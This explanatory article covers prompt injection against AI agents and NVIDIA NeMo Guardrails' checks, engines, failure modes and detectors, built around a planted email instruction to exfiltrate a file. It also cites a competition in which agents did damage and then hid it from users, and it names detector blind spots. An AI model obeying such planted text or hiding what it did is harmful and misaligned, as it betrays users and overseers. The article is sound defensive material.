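# Real-time guardrails against prompt injection in AI agents, and their integration with NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails

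## Prompt injection in AI agents and the points where it can be checked

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. If a chatbot has no access to tools or private data, the worst result is usually an embarrassing reply. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. An attacker who redirects an agent can use its tools to leak files, misdirect payments or delete data, depending on what the agent is allowed to do.

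Developers have responded with guardrails, which are checks outside the main model that can allow, change or block inputs or outputs while the system runs. NVIDIA's open-source NeMo Guardrails is one toolkit for running them. A guardrail's position in the agent's loop determines which text it can examine and which harm it can still prevent.

### The agent loop

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI assistant to read a supplier's latest email and set a reminder to pay the invoice. The assistant can call functions to search mail, open files, create reminders and send messages. It then proceeds as follows.

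1. The application, which is the ordinary program code around the model, takes the bookkeeper's request and adds it to a list of messages. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, already stand at the top of that list.
2. The application sends the whole list to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools.
3. The model replies with a tool call: a structured request that the application run a named function with given arguments. In this case the function searches the mailbox and the argument is the supplier's name.
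4. The application runs the function. The model never touches the mailbox itself.
5. The function returns the email, and the application appends it to the list as a tool result.
6. The application calls the model again with the longer list. The model finds the due date in the email and replies with a second tool call, this time to create the reminder. After one more round it writes a final answer to the bookkeeper.

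Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) formalize the same loop in *ClawGuard*. The history H is a sequence of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and content. At every step the model produces either plain text or a tool call (t, q), where t is a tool and q is its argument. The tool returns a result o = t(q), and the history grows to H′ = H · (tool, o), where the dot means "append". This step adds o to the history without checking it, so the model reads whatever the tool returned at every later step.

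Suppose the supplier's email also contains an instruction to send a file from the company's drive to an outside address. The instruction enters the history at step 5, in the same message as the due date. At step 6 the model may reply with two calls, one that creates the reminder and one that sends the file. Both calls are well formed and name functions the assistant is allowed to use, so an application without guardrails runs both.

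### One channel for instructions and data

Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported this weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. It became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence and instead followed an instruction inside it. Adding a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks did not help. The day after Goodside's post, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

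In an SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a command where the site expects ordinary input, such as a name. The site inserts this text into its own database query, written in SQL, and the database runs the command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the input can never run as a command. Willison hoped for a language model that would likewise take instructions and data separately, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

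In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a database handles commands and stored values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Engineers therefore have no separate operation to which they could confine the data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed the way SQL injection was, and recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone who lacks them can always, with enough effort, trick it into misusing.

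Role tags mark the boundaries between messages, but models can still confuse one role with another. The application wraps each message in these tags, and developers train models to give the system prompt more authority than the user, and the user more than a tool result. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the tags determine the role a model internally assigns to text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they ran the probes on text that sounded like a user's message but was tagged as a tool result. If the tag alone determined the role, the probes should have put the probability of "user" near zero. In three of the models, they put it between 79% and 88%. Across 1,000 attempts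 to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

The second result is a correlation, and a probe is an indirect measurement. Still, the finding fits David C's description of the role tag as one more cue in a single stream of text, where the attacker controls most of the other cues. The application, by contrast, has an exact record of which function returned which text, because its own code put each message into the list. A guardrail outside the model can rely on that record regardless of how the text sounds.

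### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In Goodside's examples, the attacker and the user were the same person. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone else plants instructions in material that an application will later retrieve, without ever talking to the model. The paper compares processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code from the internet. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications built on GPT-4. The paper singles out email assistants as exposed because they read strangers' messages, have access to personal data and can send mail. An attacker can email the instructions directly to a target instead of waiting for a search to find a planted web page, and the assistant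 could then pass the attack on to the user's contacts.

In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In a direct injection, the primary user adds instructions that work against the developer's. An indirect injection comes from a third party with what the taxonomy calls resource control, the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will take in, and the primary user is then often the victim. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous.

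Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collection of posts going back to 2022, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by mechanism. Prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model and needs no such application. The categories overlap, since an indirect injection can use jailbreaking techniques, but the distinction matters when choosing a detector. A detector trained on jailbreaks looks for attempts to extract forbidden content, so it can miss a request to send someone a file, which contains none and is routine in office work. The request in the supplier's email is an attack because it came from the supplier rather than the bookkeeper. Willison therefore warns against buying a jailbreak filter as protection against injection.

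### Where a check can sit

A guardrail can inspect the user's input, the tool result, the tool call or the final answer, and the agent's operating environment can impose its own limits.

A check on the user's input looks for direct injections and jailbreaks. In the running example, it finds an honest request and correctly lets it through, but an application that screens only user input leaves the supplier's email unexamined. The user's input is also the only statement of what the user wants that was made before any third-party text entered the history. The system that Zhao and colleagues built uses it to derive rules for the task before the first tool runs.

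The tool result is where the attacker's words first appear. A check between steps 4 and 5 can withhold the email or cut out a passage, and if it works, the model never reads the instruction. But legitimate emails are full of instructions too, such as "Please pay by the 30th", which the bookkeeper needs. Zhao and colleagues add that tool results are often too long and varied to inspect exhaustively, and that attackers can disguise an instruction or build up an unsafe command over several steps. They also describe two ways that planted text can bypass this check by reaching the model outside a tool result. It can be in the descriptions of tools from outside providers, which the model reads before it calls any tool, or in "skills", files of reusable instructions that agents can load and that anyone may have published.

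A check on the tool call has less text to examine but more evidence to use. It receives a function name and arguments, in this case a file and an outside address, before the call is carried out. The call is well formed, so a test of the format alone would pass it. A test against the bookkeeper's request has good reason to block it, because setting a reminder does not involve sending a file to anyone. Attacks don't always produce such a clear mismatch. For a public competition in attacking agents, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, deliberately chose harmful actions close to the agent's ongoing work. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the planted text gets the assistant to mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read. Marking emails as read is ordinary work for a mail assistant.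 If the attacker in the running example had wanted only a reminder with the wrong date, the harmful call would have looked much like the right one.

A check on the final answer comes too late to stop the agent from sending the file. The answer may not mention what happened, either. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the damage and then gave the user a reply with no sign of it. A check at this point can still stop data from leaking through the answer itself. NIST lists displaying images in a chatbot's answer as a possible leak of this kind.

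The operating environment consists of the accounts, file permissions and network rules under which the application runs the tools. Limits at this level don't require any judgement about the text. If the assistant's account cannot open the file, or the mail server refuses unknown outside addresses, the attack fails even if the model follows the injected instruction and every other check misses it. David C would put most of the effort into fixed limits on what the system can do, and repeats a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule would keep the file safe, but applied strictly it would also prevent the reminder, because a supplier has no right to write in the bookkeeper's calendar.

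### Measuring a guardrail

Because of that trade-off, evaluating a guardrail takes more than one number. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. False-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a check flags. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the guardrail on.

A guardrail can reach an attack success rate of zero by blocking everything, including harmless tasks, while switching it off brings the false-positive rate to zero but lets attacks through. Utility drops when a guardrail blocks everything, but it gives little information about which check caused the loss, and it can miss false alarms because an agent can sometimes finish the task another way. The false-positive rate is a better guide to these errors, though its effect depends on how often the check runs. If an agent reads 20 tool results in a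 task, a check with a 1% false-positive rate per result interrupts about 18% of harmless tasks, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). False alarms also far outnumber real attacks when attacks are rare. If one email in 10,000 carries an injection, a detector that catches every injection at a 1% false-positive rate still raises about a hundred false alarms for each real attack.

An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it is weak, since an agent that misuses its tools will fail at the attacker's task too. Its utility without the guardrail is therefore a necessary baseline.

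Even the simplest of the three measures depends on what the evaluators count. Dziemian and colleagues divide successful attacks by all attempts, which gives success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% for the 13 models in their competition. In total, participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 attacks for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The rate also depends on the definition of success. In the scenarios that required concealment, an attack counted as a failure if the agent did the damage and then openly reported it.

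The rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. A fixed attack set is written in advance and does not change in response to the defence under test, while an adaptive attacker revises the attack using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it.

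## How NeMo Guardrails runs its checks

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source Python library that NVIDIA built for chatbots. It puts checks around an application's calls to a language model. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) described a runtime that works as a proxy. The runtime receives the user's message first and determines how to call the model, and the model's reply passes back through it. A developer could use it to keep a chatbot on topic, make it follow a set script, or have it refuse harmful requests.

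The paper uses "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably for attacks that manipulate the input to get harmful output, so its safety checks examine the user's message and the model's reply. Rebedea and colleagues tested them on an equal mix of harmful and helpful prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own blocked 93% of the harmful prompts. With one check on the input and another on the output, it blocked nearly 99%, but also 2% of the helpful requests. That is a good result on a fixed set of requests for harmful content, but it is weak evidence of how the checks would handle an instruction hidden in a supplier's email. The paper advises developers not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety if they can avoid it.

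The library has since grown into a general tool for running checks, both NVIDIA's own and those of security companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and F5. The newest version, 0.25.0, was released on November 19, 2026, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *nemoguardrails*. Version 0.24.1 was the most downloaded over the preceding quarter, with about a third of all downloads.

### Rail types and configuration

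A rail is the toolkit's name for one configured guardrail. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* sorts rails into five types by the moment at which they run:

- Input rails run on the user's message before the model receives it.
- Retrieval rails run on passages that the toolkit has fetched from a knowledge base, such as a company's collection of policy documents.
- Dialog rails run once the toolkit has worked out what the user wants, and they steer the conversation from there.
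- Execution rails run before and after a custom action, which is a Python function that the developer has registered with the toolkit.
- Output rails run on the model's reply before the user gets it.

The supplier's email from the bookkeeper's request doesn't fit well into any of these rail types. It isn't a user message, it doesn't come from the toolkit's knowledge base, and an execution rail doesn't cover it because the application, not the toolkit, runs the mail search. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* therefore lists tool rails as a separate category for the model's tool calls and their results.

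Developers choose their rails in a file called config.yml. YAML, the format of this file, uses indentation to show what belongs to what. A small configuration looks like this:

```yaml
models:
  - type: main                # the model that answers the user
    engine: nim               # NVIDIA's packaging for hosted models
    model: meta/llama-3.1-70b-instruct
  - type: content_safety      # a smaller model that only classifies text
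    engine: nim
    model: nvidia/llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety

rails:
  input:                      # checks on the user's message
    parallel: True            # run them at the same time
    flows:
      - content safety check input $model=content_safety
      - self check input      # asks a model to judge the message
  output:                     # checks on the reply
    flows:
      - content safety check output $model=content_safety
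```

Each line under "flows" names a ready-made check, and the "$model" part selects which of the models above runs it. The prompts for these checks go in a second file.

Behind the names stand flows written in Colang, a language that NVIDIA designed for describing sequences of events, including conversations. A developer who only wants ready-made checks can leave Colang alone. One who wants a custom check writes the test itself in Python and a few lines of Colang to act on the result:

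```colang
$result = await CheckPaymentRequestAction(text=$user_message)

if $result.is_blocked
  bot refuse to respond       # choose the reply
  abort                       # stop processing the message
```

Colang has two incompatible versions, 1.0 and 2.x. In 2.x, even the standard checkpoints are flows. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Flows* defines one flow that receives the user's text and another that receives the model's text, each before any further processing.

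### A request through LLMRails

LLMRails, the original engine, supports the whole Colang language. Suppose a developer has configured every type of rail for a company's chatbot, and a supplier asks the chatbot when the company pays its invoices.

1. The engine runs the input rails on the question. If one of them blocks it, the Colang flow picks a refusal and processing ends.
2. The engine turns the question into what Rebedea and colleagues call a canonical form, a short label in plain English such as "ask about payment terms". It searches an index for the developer's most similar examples, puts them into a prompt and has a language model write the label. Older chatbot software chose from a closed list at this point. Here the model can write a label that nobody defined in advance.
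3. The engine decides the next step. If the label matches one of the developer's flows, the flow determines it. If not, the model proposes a step by analogy. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel service whose developer wrote a flow for booking bus tickets, from which the model should work out a similar one for flights.
4. The model writes a reply that fits the chosen step. Retrieval rails check any passages fetched from the knowledge base, and execution rails check any custom action that the flow calls.
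5. The engine runs the output rails on the reply and returns it.

Steps 2 to 4 can take three language model calls per reply, plus any the checks need. That may be worth the time for a scripted chatbot. In tests on banking questions, Rebedea and colleagues found that each of the three steps improved performance. An agent has less use for these steps because its model already decides what to do next when it chooses a tool.

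### A request through IORails

NVIDIA added a second engine, IORails, in version 0.21.0. The *Release Notes* for that version describe it as an optimized engine for running a few of NVIDIA's own input and output checks in parallel. Version 0.22.0 added streaming, telemetry and support for reasoning models, according to its *Release Notes*.

IORails does much of its work before the first request arrives. Every ready-made rail has a manifest, a file that declares which Python function does the checking, which software packages it needs and which text it reads. At startup the engine compiles the configured rails from their manifests, so that it can later call those functions directly and skip Colang. A request then goes through these steps:

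1. The request enters a queue of limited length. If the queue is full, the engine rejects it.
2. The engine runs the input rails. If one blocks, it returns a fixed refusal.
3. The engine calls the main model once.
4. The engine runs the output rails and returns the reply or the refusal.

IORails keeps no memory of the conversation between requests. This matters little for an agent, since the application in an agent loop already sends the full list of messages each time.

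NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 87 entries, counting each ready-made check once for every position where it can run. The table draws on that count and on NVIDIA's feature comparison.

| | LLMRails | IORails |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output rails | Yes | Yes |
| Dialog, retrieval and execution rails | Yes | No |
| Colang configurations | 1.0 and 2.x | 1.0 only |
| The developer's own Python actions | Yes | No |
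| Checks on images | Yes | No |
| Conversation state between requests | Yes | No |
| Rails in parallel | Yes | Yes, unless one rewrites text |
| Speculative generation | No | Yes, without streaming |
| Limit on simultaneous requests | No | Yes |
| Ready-made checks, out of 87 | 81 | 68 |

The 19 entries missing from IORails consist of all 11 retrieval checks, seven output checks that need retrieved passages or an earlier prompt, and one jailbreak check with an unresolved software conflict. The six missing from LLMRails examine individual tool calls and tool results, and NVIDIA has reserved them for IORails. An agent that reads its documents through tools therefore loses little by moving to IORails, the newer engine, provided its developer doesn't need custom Python checks.

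NVIDIA recommends creating a "Guardrails" object, which selects IORails if that engine can run everything in the configuration. Otherwise, the object switches to the older engine, LLMRails, and logs the reason. A small edit to the configuration, such as adding a retrieval rail, can therefore change the engine, and with it the error handling and the available metrics. If "require_iorails" is set, the object raises an error at startup instead of switching. Even without that setting, it raises the same error if IORails cannot run a configuration that includes per-tool checks, because LLMRails would leave those checks out. Code that creates LLMRails directly stays on that engine unless someone sets an environment variable.

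### Allow, block and transform

Until version 0.24.0, a check could return almost any Python value, and the toolkit had to interpret it as safe or unsafe. In NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, one example returns True when the text is safe, and another returns True when it has found a hallucination. Small mapping functions translated between these conflicting conventions. A developer who forgot the mapping or got it backwards could create a check that let through what it should have stopped.

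Version 0.24.0 removed the mappings, and the toolkit no longer infers a decision from a bare True, False or number. A ready-made check must now return a RailOutcome, an object with one of three decisions. "Allow" lets the text continue unchanged, "block" stops it, and "transform" replaces it with an edited version, such as one with account numbers masked. A check that produces a score applies the threshold itself and returns a decision.

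When a check blocks a message, the engine or the Colang flow supplies the text the user sees, not the check itself. LLMRails uses the wording in the developer's flow, while IORails always returns the same sentence, so the same check can lead to different refusals in the two engines.

A transform can rewrite the user's message, the model's reply or passages from the knowledge base, but not tool results. So if a rail found a planted instruction in the supplier's email, it could not use a transform to remove the instruction and pass along the due date.

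Transforms also conflict with running checks in parallel. Suppose one input rail masks account numbers and another sends the message to an outside company for a safety check. If they run in parallel, both start from the original message, so the outside company receives the unmasked account numbers. IORails avoids this by running all rails in sequence whenever any of them rewrites text. The rewriting rails go first, so the others receive the rewritten text. LLMRails follows the developer's parallel setting even when a rail rewrites text, and NVIDIA warns that results may then depend on which rail finishes first.

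Streaming raises a similar difficulty because the user sees the reply piece by piece as the model writes it, and a later check cannot mask a number the user has already read. The toolkit rejects a configuration that combines streaming with a rewriting output rail, unless the configuration holds back each piece for checking before showing it.

### Checking text without generating a reply

NeMo Guardrails normally calls the main model itself. Many agents make that call in their own code instead, and they can use the library's check() method or its asynchronous version, check_async(). The method runs input or output rails on a list of messages and returns PASSED, MODIFIED or BLOCKED. It has been available in LLMRails since version 0.21.0 and in IORails since 0.24.0.

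By default, check() chooses which rails to run based on the messages' roles, as NVIDIA's *Checking Messages Against Rails* explains. User messages trigger the input rails, and assistant messages trigger the output rails. Messages with the role "tool" trigger no rails, though rails can use them as context. If the list contains neither a user nor an assistant message, the method returns PASSED. So if a developer gives it only the tool result with the supplier's email, it returns PASSED even though no rail has examined the text.

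A PASSED status can also be misleading. If the caller explicitly requests output rails but supplies no assistant text, IORails skips them and reports PASSED. NVIDIA says this is because running a rail without its text would raise an error, which would look like a block. NVIDIA tells developers to confirm that the text exists before calling the method. If a check covers both sides of a conversation and a rail rewrites only the user's message, the status is also PASSED, because it describes the assistant's text. An application that ignores this could keep using the original, unmasked message.

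According to the same document, neither engine runs tool rails from check(), but the more recent *Rail Engine Support* mentions separate checks for tool calls and tool results.

### Delay

Every check takes time, and many checks are themselves calls to a language model. If the toolkit runs rails one after another, their times add up. If it runs them in parallel, the group takes as long as its slowest member. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, the documentation of a competing product, gives the same rule. Write r for the times of the input rails, m for the main model's time and o for the times of the output rails:

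- in sequence, the total is sum(r) + m + sum(o);
- in parallel, it is max(r) + m + max(o).

NeMo Guardrails has been able to run rails in parallel since version 0.15.0, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that version. If three input rails take 200, 150 and 100 ms, the model call takes 800 ms and one output rail takes 200 ms, the total is 1,450 ms when the input rails run sequentially and 1,200 ms when they run in parallel. Parallel running helps most when the rails spend their time waiting for an outside service, and may not help when they compete for the same processor.

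IORails can also use speculative generation, which starts the main model and the input rails at the same time. The total time becomes max(max(r), m) + max(o). With a single 200 ms input rail and an 800 ms model call, this takes 800 ms instead of 1,000 ms, because the check finishes while the model is still generating. Speculative generation doesn't speed up output rails, because they need the finished reply.

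Running the rail and the model in parallel wastes work on requests that the engine then blocks. In the example, the rail takes 200 ms, so the engine cancels the model call a quarter of the way through. If the rail were slower than the model, the engine would discard a complete reply. At NVIDIA's illustrative rate of 2% unsafe requests, running the two in parallel cuts the average time in the example from 984 ms to 788 ms, but 20 in every 1,000 requests start a generation that nobody uses.

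If the model starts generating before the input check finishes, it can write a tool call, but the application cannot run that call until the engine releases the response, which happens after the input verdict. NVIDIA's assurance that no unsafe response will be seen, because output rails always check the reply, holds only if the developer has configured output rails and those rails recognize the problem. NVIDIA labels the early-start feature experimental and limits it to requests without streaming. A rail that rewrites the user's message disables the feature, because the model would otherwise start from the original text.

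NVIDIA measured the delay in *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, using 215 in-house interactions with a company-information chatbot running on Llama 3.1 70B, a model that is now old.

| Configuration | Average delay (s) | 95th percentile (s) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rails | 0.91 | 0.97 | 112.9 |
| Content safety on input and output | 1.29 | 1.38 | 101.2 |
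| The same plus jailbreak detection | 1.36 | 1.45 | 99.0 |
| The same plus topic control | 1.44 | 1.66 | 98.7 |

The first layer added 0.38 seconds, the second 0.07, and the third 0.08. Only the first layer has an output check, which has to wait for the reply. NVIDIA calls the total increase of about half a second (58%) acceptable, and it probably is for a chatbot that answers once. But an agent that ran the same rails around each of ten model calls would take about five seconds longer to finish.

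Over the same four configurations, the share of policy violations detected rose from 75% to 99%. The policies concerned the chatbot's content and topics, so those percentages don't measure how well the rails detect planted instructions. NVIDIA's current product page gives the same half-second figure for up to five rails running in parallel.

A cache should save some of this time when the same text comes up repeatedly. Since version 0.18.0, the toolkit can keep its safety models' answers in memory and reuse them, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. A new email from a stranger will usually still need a new check.

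### When a check fails

A check may also produce no verdict, for example because its safety model times out, returns something unreadable or isn't installed. A check that fails closed then blocks the item, while one that fails open lets it through.

When the Python function behind a rail raises an error, LLMRails normally replaces the reply with an internal-error message. IORails treats the error as a block, marks it as a failure and returns a similar message. However, LLMRails passes certain errors from language-model calls on to the application, and IORails passes on errors that carry an HTTP status, the numeric code a web service uses to report a problem. An overloaded safety model can therefore cause an exception in the developer's own code. If that code catches the exception and continues with the unchecked text, the agent fails open regardless of the engine's design.

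Until recently, some errors inside the toolkit counted as successful checks. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for 0.24.0 list these changes:

- If the toolkit could not parse a content-safety model's answer, the check could count as passed. It now reports the error.
- If someone asked the server's checking endpoint for rails that could not run on the supplied messages, the server silently returned a pass. It now returns an error, HTTP 422.
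- If an output rail breaks down while IORails is streaming a reply, the engine now fails closed.

The first of these faults would have been hard for a developer to notice. A safety model outputs its verdict as text, such as "safe" or "unsafe" with a list of categories, and a newer model may format it differently. With such a model, a check could have run on every message and appeared in the logs without ever blocking anything. The next patch, 0.24.1, added support for parsing responses from Nemotron 3.5, one of NVIDIA's newer models. After every upgrade, developers can test for this kind of fault by sending a few texts that the rail should block.

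Version 0.24.0 also distinguishes between a policy block in IORails, where a rail checked the text and found a violation, and a failure, where the rail itself broke. The distinction matters to whoever is on call, because a burst of blocks may be an attack, while a burst of failures is probably an outage. But check() returns BLOCKED in both cases. Only the wording of the accompanying message differs, and NVIDIA advises developers not to base decisions on it.

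Failing closed is more likely to interrupt a task the more checks the task needs. If a safety service answers 99.9% of requests and an agent needs 20 checks per task, about 2% of tasks will run into a failed check (1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02). An engine that fails closed interrupts those tasks, while one that fails open completes them without the failed check, so an attacker who can cause a failure, perhaps with a very long document, can choose which check is skipped. The toolkit's F5 integration lets developers configure retries and choose whether to fail open or closed. For an agent that can send files or money, failing closed is the safer default, and retries can prevent many of the interruptions caused by brief outages.

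A missing package is a less obvious case. IORails won't load a rail at startup if its required package is missing, while LLMRails checks for the package only when the rail first runs. Because the "Guardrails" object switches to LLMRails when IORails won't load a rail, a missing package that IORails detected at startup can still cause an error on the first live request. Setting "require_iorails" prevents this as well.

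### Readiness for production

In the README for *NeMo Guardrails* 0.17.0, NVIDIA called the release a beta and did not recommend deploying it in production. By version 0.21.0, NVIDIA had removed this disclaimer from the top of the file. Red Hat, which develops and supports the toolkit with NVIDIA, now sells it as part of a commercial platform, and Geada (2026) calls it "enterprise-ready" in *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails*.

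NVIDIA also calls running the bundled server on IORails "early release" and tells developers to test that setup with their own configurations before relying on it in production. Its *Guardrail Catalog* describes the example prompts for self-check rails, in which a language model judges the text, as a starting point that needs further evaluation and customization before production use.

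## Detecting injected instructions in text

An engine such as IORails runs a check and acts on the verdict, but the accuracy of that verdict depends on the detector behind the rail. The fastest detectors compare text with a list of patterns in a fraction of a millisecond, while the slowest call a second language model and take a second or more. In the supplier's email, a detector has to distinguish the planted request to send a file from the legitimate request to pay by the 30th.

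### Pattern matching

A regular expression describes a set of strings. For example, the pattern `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}` matches any number written in the format of a US Social Security number. According to NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*, NeMo's regex rail checks a text against the developer's list of patterns and returns which ones, if any, match. If a user's message or a model's reply matches, the toolkit refuses to continue. If a passage from the knowledge base matches, the toolkit drops only that passage.

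A developer can check text for wordings that attackers often use, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) tested 30 such patterns in English and Portuguese on a programming tutor whose students try to extract complete solutions. The patterns took 0.03 ms per query and flagged none of 111 harmless questions, but they caught only 112 of 369 attacks. Even with further rule-based layers, the system missed 25% of the English attacks and 74% of the Portuguese ones, partly because many Portuguese phrasings had no matching pattern.

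Pattern matching usually errs by missing an injection, though a broad pattern can also cause false alarms. One of NVIDIA's example configurations blocks every user message that contains an email address or the word "password". With that configuration, a bookkeeper couldn't ask the assistant to write to a specific email address.

NeMo also has two statistical tests based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* explains both:

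- The first computes the perplexity of the beginning and end of a message and flags very high values. It targets attacks in which a program has searched for a string of near-gibberish that gets a model to comply. It caught 49 of 50 such attacks and flagged 0.04% of harmless texts. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest value among those same 50 attacks, so 49 out of 50 was guaranteed.
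- The second divides a message's length by its perplexity and flags high values, which long, fluent texts tend to have. At the default setting it caught 31% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of harmless texts.

A short, fluent request planted in an email would probably pass both tests, while a long and well-written contract could fail the second.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a language model classifier with 86 million parameters, or 22 million in a faster version. It takes a string without the surrounding conversation and labels it "benign" or "malicious" based on a score between 0 and 1. In an example from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001, and a text that tells the model to ignore its instructions scores 1.000. The classifier reads up to 512 tokens at a time, so an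 application has to split longer documents and scan each part.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* classifier takes 92 ms to scan 512 tokens on an A100 data-centre GPU, and the smaller version takes 19 ms, according to the model card. The card defines "malicious" only as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful or likely to succeed. The first Prompt Guard also had an "injection" label for text that might make a model follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful. The narrower definition makes classification easier but no longer covers injections that add a request without explicitly overriding earlier instructions.

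The security company Protect AI offers a similar classifier for English text. Its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports that 99.92% of the classifier's alarms were correct on the evaluation data used during training, compared with 91.59% on 20,000 prompts from other datasets. Together with the other published scores, the lower figure implies that the classifier flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts in those datasets. Protect AI also advises against running it on system prompts, which cause false alarms. System prompts consist largely of instructions to a model, so the classifier is probably responding partly to text phrased as a command, regardless of who wrote it.

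Classifiers can learn to treat single words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack. PIGuard is another trained classifier, and its developers trained it to depend less on such words. They also published NotInject, a collection of harmless sentences that contain these words. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 3.2% of the NotInject sentences in a test that Mozilla.ai lists in its library documentation, *Prompt Guard*.

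### Embeddings and a random forest

NVIDIA's own jailbreak detector splits the work between two models. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, describe how it works:

1. An existing embedding model turns the text into a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees, reads the list. Each tree asks up to 20 questions in a row, each about whether one of the numbers is above some value, and ends at a verdict.
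3. The forest combines the verdicts into a label and a confidence score.

The embedding model stays unchanged, so adapting the detector to new attacks only requires retraining the random forest, which takes little compute. Galinkin and Sablotny collected 17,085 examples, including 1,580 jailbreaks, and used 80% of the examples for training. The jailbreaks included role-play prompts shared on internet forums and attacks generated by a security-testing tool.

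On the remaining 20%, the detector flagged 0.9% of harmless prompts and missed 22% of jailbreaks. On ToxicChat, a public collection of user prompts, it flagged 0.2% of harmless prompts but missed 81% of jailbreaks. Its best result was on a collection called JailbreakHub, where it flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts and missed 4.35% of jailbreaks.

The JailbreakHub result, which NVIDIA repeats in the model card for *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, probably overstates the detector's accuracy on unseen prompts. JailbreakHub comes from the same study by Shen and colleagues that supplied most of the training data, so the detector had probably trained on many of the test prompts. If it had trained on four-fifths of them and got all of those right, missing 22% of the rest would give an overall miss rate of about 4.4%, almost exactly the published figure. The model card lists a partly different mix of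 training data, so the released version may differ from the one in the paper.

When used as a rail, this detector fails open. If its server is down or times out, the rail logs the failure and allows the message, according to NVIDIA. This happens on both engines because the rail returns an ordinary "allow", so the engine has no error to handle. During an outage, the user and the calling application see no sign that the protection is gone.

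### Asking a language model

NeMo's self-check rails put a message into a prompt and ask a language model whether to block it, yes or no. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* gives two example prompts for user input. The shorter one asks whether the message would make a model break moderation policies. The longer one lists reasons to block a message, such as asking the model to forget its rules or to share sensitive information. Developers can edit these prompts in plain English, or run several self-checks with different prompts and models.

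This flexibility makes it easy to write rules that cause false alarms. The longer prompt, for example, blocks any message that contains code, which would make a programming assistant useless. Maiorano ran NeMo Guardrails with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the tutoring queries, and the system blocked all 369 attacks but also 18 of the 111 harmless questions (16.2%). Each query took about 1.5 seconds, and the model calls cost $12.50 per thousand queries. A more permissive configuration flagged no harmless questions and missed 2.4% of the attacks, which suggests that the rules, rather than the method, caused most of the false alarms.

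Weaker models did much worse. Galinkin and Sablotny used GPT-3.5 Turbo with a prompt from an open-source security tool, and it flagged 34% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat and 72% of those in JailbreakHub. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) prompted Mistral-7B, a small open model, to detect injected instructions. It wrongly flagged 89% to 100% of clean samples, depending on the type of text. Both models are old, and a current one would probably make far fewer such mistakes.

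A self-check can also fail when it uses a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict. If the model reaches the token limit first, the verdict is empty, and the input and output self-checks treat it as unsafe and block the message. NVIDIA tells developers to set a limit large enough for both the reasoning and the verdict. The default is 1,024 tokens.

### Testing with a secret key

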